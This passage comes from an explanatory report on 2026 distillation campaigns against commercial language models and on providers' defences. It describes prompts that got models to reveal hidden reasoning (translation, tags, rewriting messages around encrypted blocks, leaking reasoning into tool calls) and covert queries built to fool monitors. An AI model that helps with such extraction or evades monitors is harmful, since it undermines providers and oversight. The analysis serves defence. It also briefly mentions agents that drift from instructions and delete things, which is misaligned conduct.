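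Other copiers tried to get the hidden text itself. Xu describes prompts that asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or to write it between particular tags. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that OpenAI traced back to the first week of July 2026. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models so that the models reproduced the protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases.

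### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies used resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts, and that one network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Later accusations involved more companies and many more exchanges. In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba. Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), has a chapter on distillation. The Hacker News (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports that seven companies were accused. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a new figure for Alibaba of more than 151 million exchanges between May and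 July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | When Anthropic reported them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | September 2026 |

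The two figures for Alibaba may overlap, so they should not be added together.

Some methods in the September report did not require the copier to invent prompts. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of the Hacker News article, says that companies secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and bought transcripts of other people's conversations with it. Such transcripts are random examples rather than queries. Because they come from real customers, they show which requests are typical, while invented prompts may not. A buyer of transcripts also sends no queries of its own. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to stop than direct attacks.

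How much text the companies obtained depends on the length of each exchange. In February, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. At a price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $1.5 million to $4 million. Exactly recovering a trillion 4-bit weights would take at least a similar number of tokens, but nobody knows how to use the tokens for that. They would also make a large set of training examples. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for its supervised fine-tuning, and Lambert thought ten times as many would be reasonable.

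For DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, the same assumption gives only about 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. Lambert called the exchanges barely enough for a substantial experiment and expected them to have a negligible effect on the company's next major model.

#### The American government's advisory

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI took a much stronger position in September. Their joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. It calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and says the Chinese government probably knew about it.

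The agencies infer this central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone is weak evidence for it. DeepSeek reported pretraining its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so billions of distilled tokens would be a tiny part of its training text. They could still have been important late in training. In *s1*, 1,000 examples at that stage nearly doubled the student's score.

Part of the advisory's account of DeepSeek also cannot be right as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both American models came out after mid-2025. The first versions of V3 and R1 came out in December 2024 and January 2025. The agencies may have meant updates that DeepSeek later released under similar names, but the list cannot explain how DeepSeek built the first versions.

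### How much distillation explains

Anthropic says that Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities they extracted from American models. A report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2026), describes adversarial distillation as a strategic vulnerability and as one reason China can follow the American leaders more closely. An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". The article relies on disclosures by American AI companies, including OpenAI's statement to a committee of Congress that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, so it does not independently confirm those companies' claims.

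DeepSeek answered an earlier version of this accusation in 2025, when its paper on R1 appeared in *Nature*. Its researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI systems. Martindale reports that the Chinese government responded to the accusations of September 2026 by threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

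Lambert accepts that the campaigns took place and that Anthropic has good reason to worry, but doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' capabilities. One reason is that collecting a strong model's answers does not by itself improve a student. Researchers still have to find out which outputs help their particular model and how to combine them with other data. Lambert thinks Chinese companies have probably become very good at this research problem because they have too few advanced chips. Paying for API access in effect lets them use another company's chips.

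Lambert's main argument concerns reinforcement learning, which the best models now need on a large scale. A student that imitates a teacher is trained only on situations that arise in the teacher's text. When it works alone, it makes mistakes and reaches situations its training never covered. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the student off course, it would stay on course for 1,000 tokens only 37% of the time. Reinforcement learning addresses this by training the student on its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computation, and another company's model cannot do it.

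DeepSeek's experiments with R1 suggest that this argument applies less to a company with a small student. DeepSeek trained the Qwen model with 32 billion weights by large-scale reinforcement learning, without distillation, and it solved 47.0% of the AIME 2024 problems. The same base model solved 72.6% after distillation from R1, which also took less computation. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

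However, a distilled student can overtake its teacher. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once Anthropic's best model, despite being smaller than Claude Opus, and credits much of its success to distillation from unreleased versions of Opus. If that is right, companies that distil American models need not always stay behind them.

After Lambert wrote in February, Anthropic attributed to Alibaba a campaign with about nine times as many exchanges as the three February campaigns combined, so the small size of DeepSeek's campaign is no longer a good guide to the practice in general. The argument about reinforcement learning does not depend on these numbers, but a teacher model can also contribute to reinforcement learning by writing tasks and grading attempts.

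The companies' behaviour suggests that they found the answers useful. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But this does not show how much the answers improved MiniMax's own model. Measuring that would require training the model twice, with and without Claude's answers, and keeping everything else the same. Only the accused companies have the data to do this for their own models.

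## Whether a provider can answer queries and still prevent copying

A company that sells access to a model has to give customers useful answers, but it can decide who may ask, which questions to answer, how much information each answer contains, and whether to alter the model's output. Defences against copying adjust one or more of these choices.

### Finding out who is asking

A provider can refuse to serve known copiers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. But a copier who loses one account can open another, so the provider also has to work out which accounts belong together. In DeepSeek's case, the clues included shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. Anthropic also used information attached to the requests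 to trace them to particular researchers at the company. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

These clues do not depend on what the copier asks, and copiers try to remove them. Anthropic found resellers mixing distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. The American agencies describe systems that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

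A provider can also make copying require more computation without refusing anyone. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making a user's computer solve a puzzle before the user can read an answer. The puzzles get harder as an account's queries reveal more information. The provider estimates this by training several models on separate parts of its data and measuring how much they disagree about a query. In tests on image classifiers, the puzzles multiplied the computation copiers needed by up to 100, and the computation ordinary users needed by at most about two. The answers stay accurate. However, the provider makes the estimate separately for each account, so a copier with thousands of accounts may look like thousands of light users.

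### What a monitor has to achieve

A provider that cannot identify its clients has to detect copying from their queries. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) studies monitors that examine a client's queries to detect whether the client is trying to copy the model. A defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches copiers before they can reconstruct the model. A provider can achieve completeness by admitting everyone or soundness by blocking everyone, so the difficulty is achieving both at once.

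Karchmer gives a simple argument for how a monitor could prevent copying. Suppose honest customers' inputs are independent draws from some distribution D, and the monitor ensures that every client's inputs look like such draws. A copier then gets nothing better than random examples, so copying fails if the hidden function comes from a class that is hard to learn from such examples. The class must be hard to learn on average, for a randomly chosen member, because a provider gains little if only a few unusual members are hard to learn.

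Such a monitor could stop the Kushilevitz–Mansour method, for example, by blocking anyone who sends two inputs that match in almost every bit. The method relies on such pairs, and a customer with uniformly random inputs would almost never send one.

But the monitor has only a list of inputs and can run only efficient tests on them. A copier might be able to send inputs that pass every efficient test for randomness but are secretly related to one another.

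### Queries in disguise

In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) show how to construct such queries. They imagine a biologist, Alice, who wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its activity. Anyone can watch her laboratory experiments, but she wants to be the only person who learns anything from them.

Canetti and Karchmer's definition allows the observer to see every query and answer. An efficient simulator must be able to produce a convincing imitation of this record from random examples alone. An efficient observer therefore learns no more from watching Alice than it could from some random examples. The simulator is also not given the kind of model Alice is looking for, so her queries don't reveal that either. As far as they knew, an observer could learn the function by watching any earlier algorithm that used queries.

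Noisy parities show how a disguise can work. Suppose the hidden function is a parity on 10,000 bits, and 1% of its answers are wrong at random. The learner wants to know whether bit 17 is in the secret set. The direct method is to query an input with a 1 in position 17 and zeros elsewhere, which any monitor would notice. In a simplified version of covert learning, the learner instead does the following:

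1. It queries 20,000 random inputs and records the answers.
2. It secretly picks 100 of these inputs, adds them together bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, and flips bit 17 of the sum.
3. It queries the result.

If every answer is correct, adding the last answer to the 100 recorded ones cancels everything except the effect of bit 17, so the total is 1 if bit 17 is in the secret set and 0 otherwise. With 1% noise, the total is right about 56.5% of the time. If the learner repeats steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times, picking a new secret group each time, the chance that a majority vote is wrong falls below one in ten million. Learning all 10,000 bits this way takes about 20 million queries.

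To catch the learner, a monitor would have to detect that the last input is nearly the sum of 100 earlier ones, and there are more than 10^270 ways to choose 100 inputs from 20,000. Distinguishing such a sum from a new random input is another form of the noisy parity problem, which cryptographers call learning parity with noise (LPN). If LPN is hard, no efficient monitor can distinguish the learner's queries and their answers from random inputs with noisy labels, or find the secret parity from them.

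Canetti and Karchmer also constructed a covert learner for decision trees. It works because a small tree is close to a combination of parities, each over a few bits.

Karchmer used covert learning to prove that monitoring cannot protect small decision trees in general. Suppose an efficient monitor has a 99% chance of admitting an honest client who sends random inputs. A covert learner disguises its queries so that no efficient test can tell them from random ones, so the monitor must admit the learner almost 99% of the time. The learner then reconstructs the tree. Therefore no efficient monitor with even this basic form of completeness can be sound. The copier can prepare all the queries in advance and does not need to know how the monitor works.

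The proof assumes that LPN is subexponentially hard, meaning that solving it takes at least 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c above zero. The best known algorithms are consistent with this. A monitor with unlimited computing power could still detect the disguise by trying every way of choosing the 100 inputs.

### The distance to language models

These results concern functions of bits, and honest clients are assumed to submit random bits. Karchmer extends covert learning to some distributions of independent but unbalanced bits, though only for functions that depend on about log n of their n input bits. Customers of a language model write sentences, whose words are far from independent. A disguised query made by adding random strings together would look like gibberish, which a monitor could easily flag. The theorem therefore does not show that someone can secretly reconstruct a language model.

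The argument for monitoring is also hard to apply to language models. Monitoring protects functions that are hard to learn from random examples, whereas language models acquire most of their abilities from examples. A distiller can use the kinds of prompts that ordinary customers send, so restricting it to those prompts does little to hinder copying.

The number of questions and their concentration on a few subjects are still unusual. Anthropic looks for both, as well as for repeated prompt structures. But copiers can spread their questions over many accounts. Moonshot's reported total of 3.4 million exchanges, divided among 20,000 accounts, would be only 170 per account. Monitoring each account separately would probably miss this, so Anthropic also has tools for detecting coordination between accounts. The American agencies recommend that providers share such information, because copiers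 divide their work among several companies and cloud platforms.

Karchmer's theorem concerns only what a monitor can infer from queries, not from payment records or network addresses. A provider can still catch a copier whose queries are perfectly disguised if the same credit card paid for 500 accounts.

### Answers that reveal less

A provider can also limit how much a copier learns from each answer. Suppose a copier has to identify one of M equally likely functions, and each answer reveals at most I bits about which one it is, on average. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, shows that a copier who accepts an error probability of ε needs at least

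((1 − ε) log₂ M − 1) / I

queries. Take the earlier example of a student model whose training has left 2^1,000 candidates, and let ε be 1%. If each answer reveals 16 bits, the copier needs at least 62 queries. At one bit per answer the minimum is 989, and at a hundredth of a bit it is 98,900.

The formula gives a lower limit on the number of queries, and real copiers may need far more. With a pseudorandom function, a few hundred answers contain enough information to identify the key, but no efficient method can extract it. The formula still explains why providers hide scores. Label-only attacks on small ReLU networks needed billions of queries, and the cheap attack on a language model's last layer stopped working once APIs no longer offered log-probabilities and logit biases together.

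The abilities customers pay for are harder to protect from copying without making the product worse. A login page can answer "yes" to someone who knows the password without telling them anything new. A translation is useful because it contains information the customer did not have, and someone trying to copy the model receives the same information. Shorter or vaguer translations would be less useful to both.

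*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes this trade-off with a curve that compares what honest users and copiers gain from the provider's answers. A defence is worth using only if it reduces the copiers' gain more than the honest users' gain. The provider looks for the defence that does best against the copier's strongest response to it.

Random errors can hurt customers more than copiers. Suppose a provider sells the answers of a parity function on 100 bits and deliberately gets a random 10% of them wrong. Customers receive answers that are 90% accurate. A copier can still find the secret set of bits that defines the function, because noisy parities are easy to learn with queries, and the copy is then right on every input. The errors don't mislead the copier because they have no pattern that a learner would mistake for part of the function.

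### Answers that mislead the copier

Altering answers hinders copying only if the answers are wrong or unhelpful in a way that still affects a model trained on them. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly change their responses when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the copier gains less from them.

A provider that alters its answers to suspected copiers will also alter some answers to honest customers. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a copier, and a monitor flags 90% of copiers' requests and only 0.1% of honest ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 900 from copiers and 999 from honest customers, so more than half of the altered answers would go to honest customers. A customer whose request is refused can complain or use another service, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may rely on it without learning that it was altered. When a reseller's account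 mixes requests from copiers and honest customers, even correctly flagging the account would harm the honest customers.

A provider could avoid singling anyone out by altering every customer's answers slightly enough that they remained useful. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for reasoning traces. The provider keeps two versions of a small proxy model that stands in for the copier's student. It shifts the weights of one version slightly in the direction that makes it worse at some task, such as mathematics. Before the teacher writes each token, the provider compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the possible tokens. If the worse version gives a token a higher probability, training on that token would probably make a student worse at the task, so the provider makes the teacher write such tokens more often.

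For example, suppose the teacher gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%. The normal proxy gives each 50%, and the worse proxy gives A 40% and B 60%. Dividing the worse proxy's probabilities by the normal proxy's gives ratios of 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B. At one strength setting, the provider multiplies the teacher's probabilities by the squares of these ratios. This gives 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384 for A and 0.4 × 1.44 = 0.576 for B, or 40% and 60% after rescaling. The less instructive token, B, is now the more likely one. If the teacher had given A 99.9%, the same change would have left A at 99.8%. The method therefore mostly affects choices where the teacher's probabilities are close.

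In Savani and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, students learned much less from the altered traces than from ordinary traces by an equally accurate teacher. However, stronger alterations made the teacher less accurate, and the provider must run the proxy models for every token. The method also relies on the copier's student resembling the proxy, which the provider cannot check.

Other methods change the text more, which can make the traces very hard for users to follow. A provider might instead alter only a few important sentences, since *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that some sentences influence the rest of a reasoning trace much more than others. These changes would be harder to notice, but finding the important sentences takes a lot of computation.

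Copiers can also test the answers they receive. The American agencies say that Chinese companies already use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. A copier can discard any program that fails its tests, so alterations that make final answers wrong are easy to filter out. Alterations that leave the final answer correct are harder to catch, although a copier could ask its own model to rewrite the reasoning, which might remove the harmful wording.

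Canetti and Karchmer also studied a version of their model in which an untrusted intermediary can change the answers before they reach the learner. The learner also has some random examples that are known to be correct. For parities and decision trees, the learner either obtains a good model or detects the tampering and stops. This result does not carry over directly to a provider, which owns the function and knows every correct answer. But a copier can take the same precaution by regularly asking questions to which it already knows good answers.

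### Keeping the reasoning hidden

Student models learn better from reasoning traces than from summaries, and providers put much of their effort in 2026 into hiding these traces. Outsiders could still recover hidden traces from commercial models in August 2026, but providers have since made this much harder.

Hiding a model's reasoning is complicated because the model needs it to continue a long conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a support page for developers, explains that the API returns the reasoning as an encrypted block. The customer's software cannot read the block but sends it back with the next request, along with the earlier messages. A copier could keep the block, rewrite the messages before it, and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. The encryption worked as intended, but the model could read the reasoning and the copier controlled much of the rest of the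 model's input.

The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the block removed. The rule applies to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. For four models released earlier in the year, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts.

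Honest developers also edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation, add reminders or change the available tools. Some of these developers have to rewrite their programs. Those who let the API remove the blocks can end up paying for many more output tokens, presumably because Claude has to work things out again. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common edits and says that consistent conversations save money by making stored prompts easier to reuse.

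OpenAI has introduced a similar rule. O'Shei reports that if someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that followed it. OpenAI also scans the instructions its models send to outside tools, because a copier could ask a model to put its reasoning in them.

In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts succeed independently, a copier who needs 1,000 traces would need about 1,900 attempts against the older model and 500,000 against the newer one. A copier who can try without limit could still collect them, so the protection also depends on limiting repeated attempts.

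According to Xu, Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to block or repair attempts to extract reasoning, and it sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. Since September 24, it has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, as long as the safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, a standard the classifier meets. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

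#### How much the measures have achieved

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the new methods had reduced the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens extracted, so it does not estimate how much less the copiers' models learn.

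Even after a large fall in the number of tokens, a copier can have enough left to be useful. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train the students of R1. If a copier had been able to collect that many traces before, a fall of 90 to 99% would leave between 8,000 and 80,000. The *s1* experiment improved a student considerably with 1,000 well-chosen examples. But the copier would have fewer traces to choose from than before, and might no longer cover many different subjects. The figure of 90 to 99% also depends on how well Anthropic can recognise extraction, since it leaves out any copier whose method goes undetected.

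Anthropic acknowledges that the measures have drawbacks. They make work for developers, and the classifier blocks a small share of legitimate requests, which customers still pay for. At a rate of 0.1%, it would block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Xu also reports that Anthropic gave up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away copiers who would have paid for trillions of tokens. At $10 per million tokens, each trillion would bring in $10 million. A provider that does nothing keeps this income, and copiers can move to whichever provider has the weakest defences, so Anthropic is urging other companies to adopt similar measures.

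O'Shei objects that hidden reasoning makes AI agents harder to supervise. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, a customer may notice the problem only after the agent has deleted something. This loss of oversight affects honest customers even if the classifier never makes a mistake, so the false-positive rate does not measure it.

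### Transcripts from honest customers

All the defences so far assume that the copier, or someone working for the copier, sends the queries. According to Anthropic's September report, some companies instead bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

A developer might use a model every day to repair software and later sell the records. The developer's identity is genuine, the queries really are for repairing software, and their volume is normal, so a complete monitor has to admit this customer. However much computing power the monitor has, it cannot detect the sale from the queries, because the sale happens later and elsewhere. The buyer does not need covert learning, because there is nothing in the queries to disguise.

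Random examples like these would not be enough to copy a function that is hard to learn unless the copier chooses the inputs, but they are well suited to training a language model.

A provider can still protect the hidden reasoning in a transcript. On Anthropic's newest models, an encrypted reasoning block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account. If a buyer of the transcript sends the block from another account, the API drops it and Claude answers without it. Anthropic says this also makes it harder for copiers to move harvested transcripts to new accounts after a ban. But the buyer can still read the questions, final answers and finished code, and train a student model on them.

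The provider does not know which customers will sell their records, so it would have to alter everyone's answers to address this problem. Its terms of service can forbid such sales, but enforcing that ban requires evidence from outside the API. If 1,000 developers each sold 150 exchanges, the buyer would have as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.
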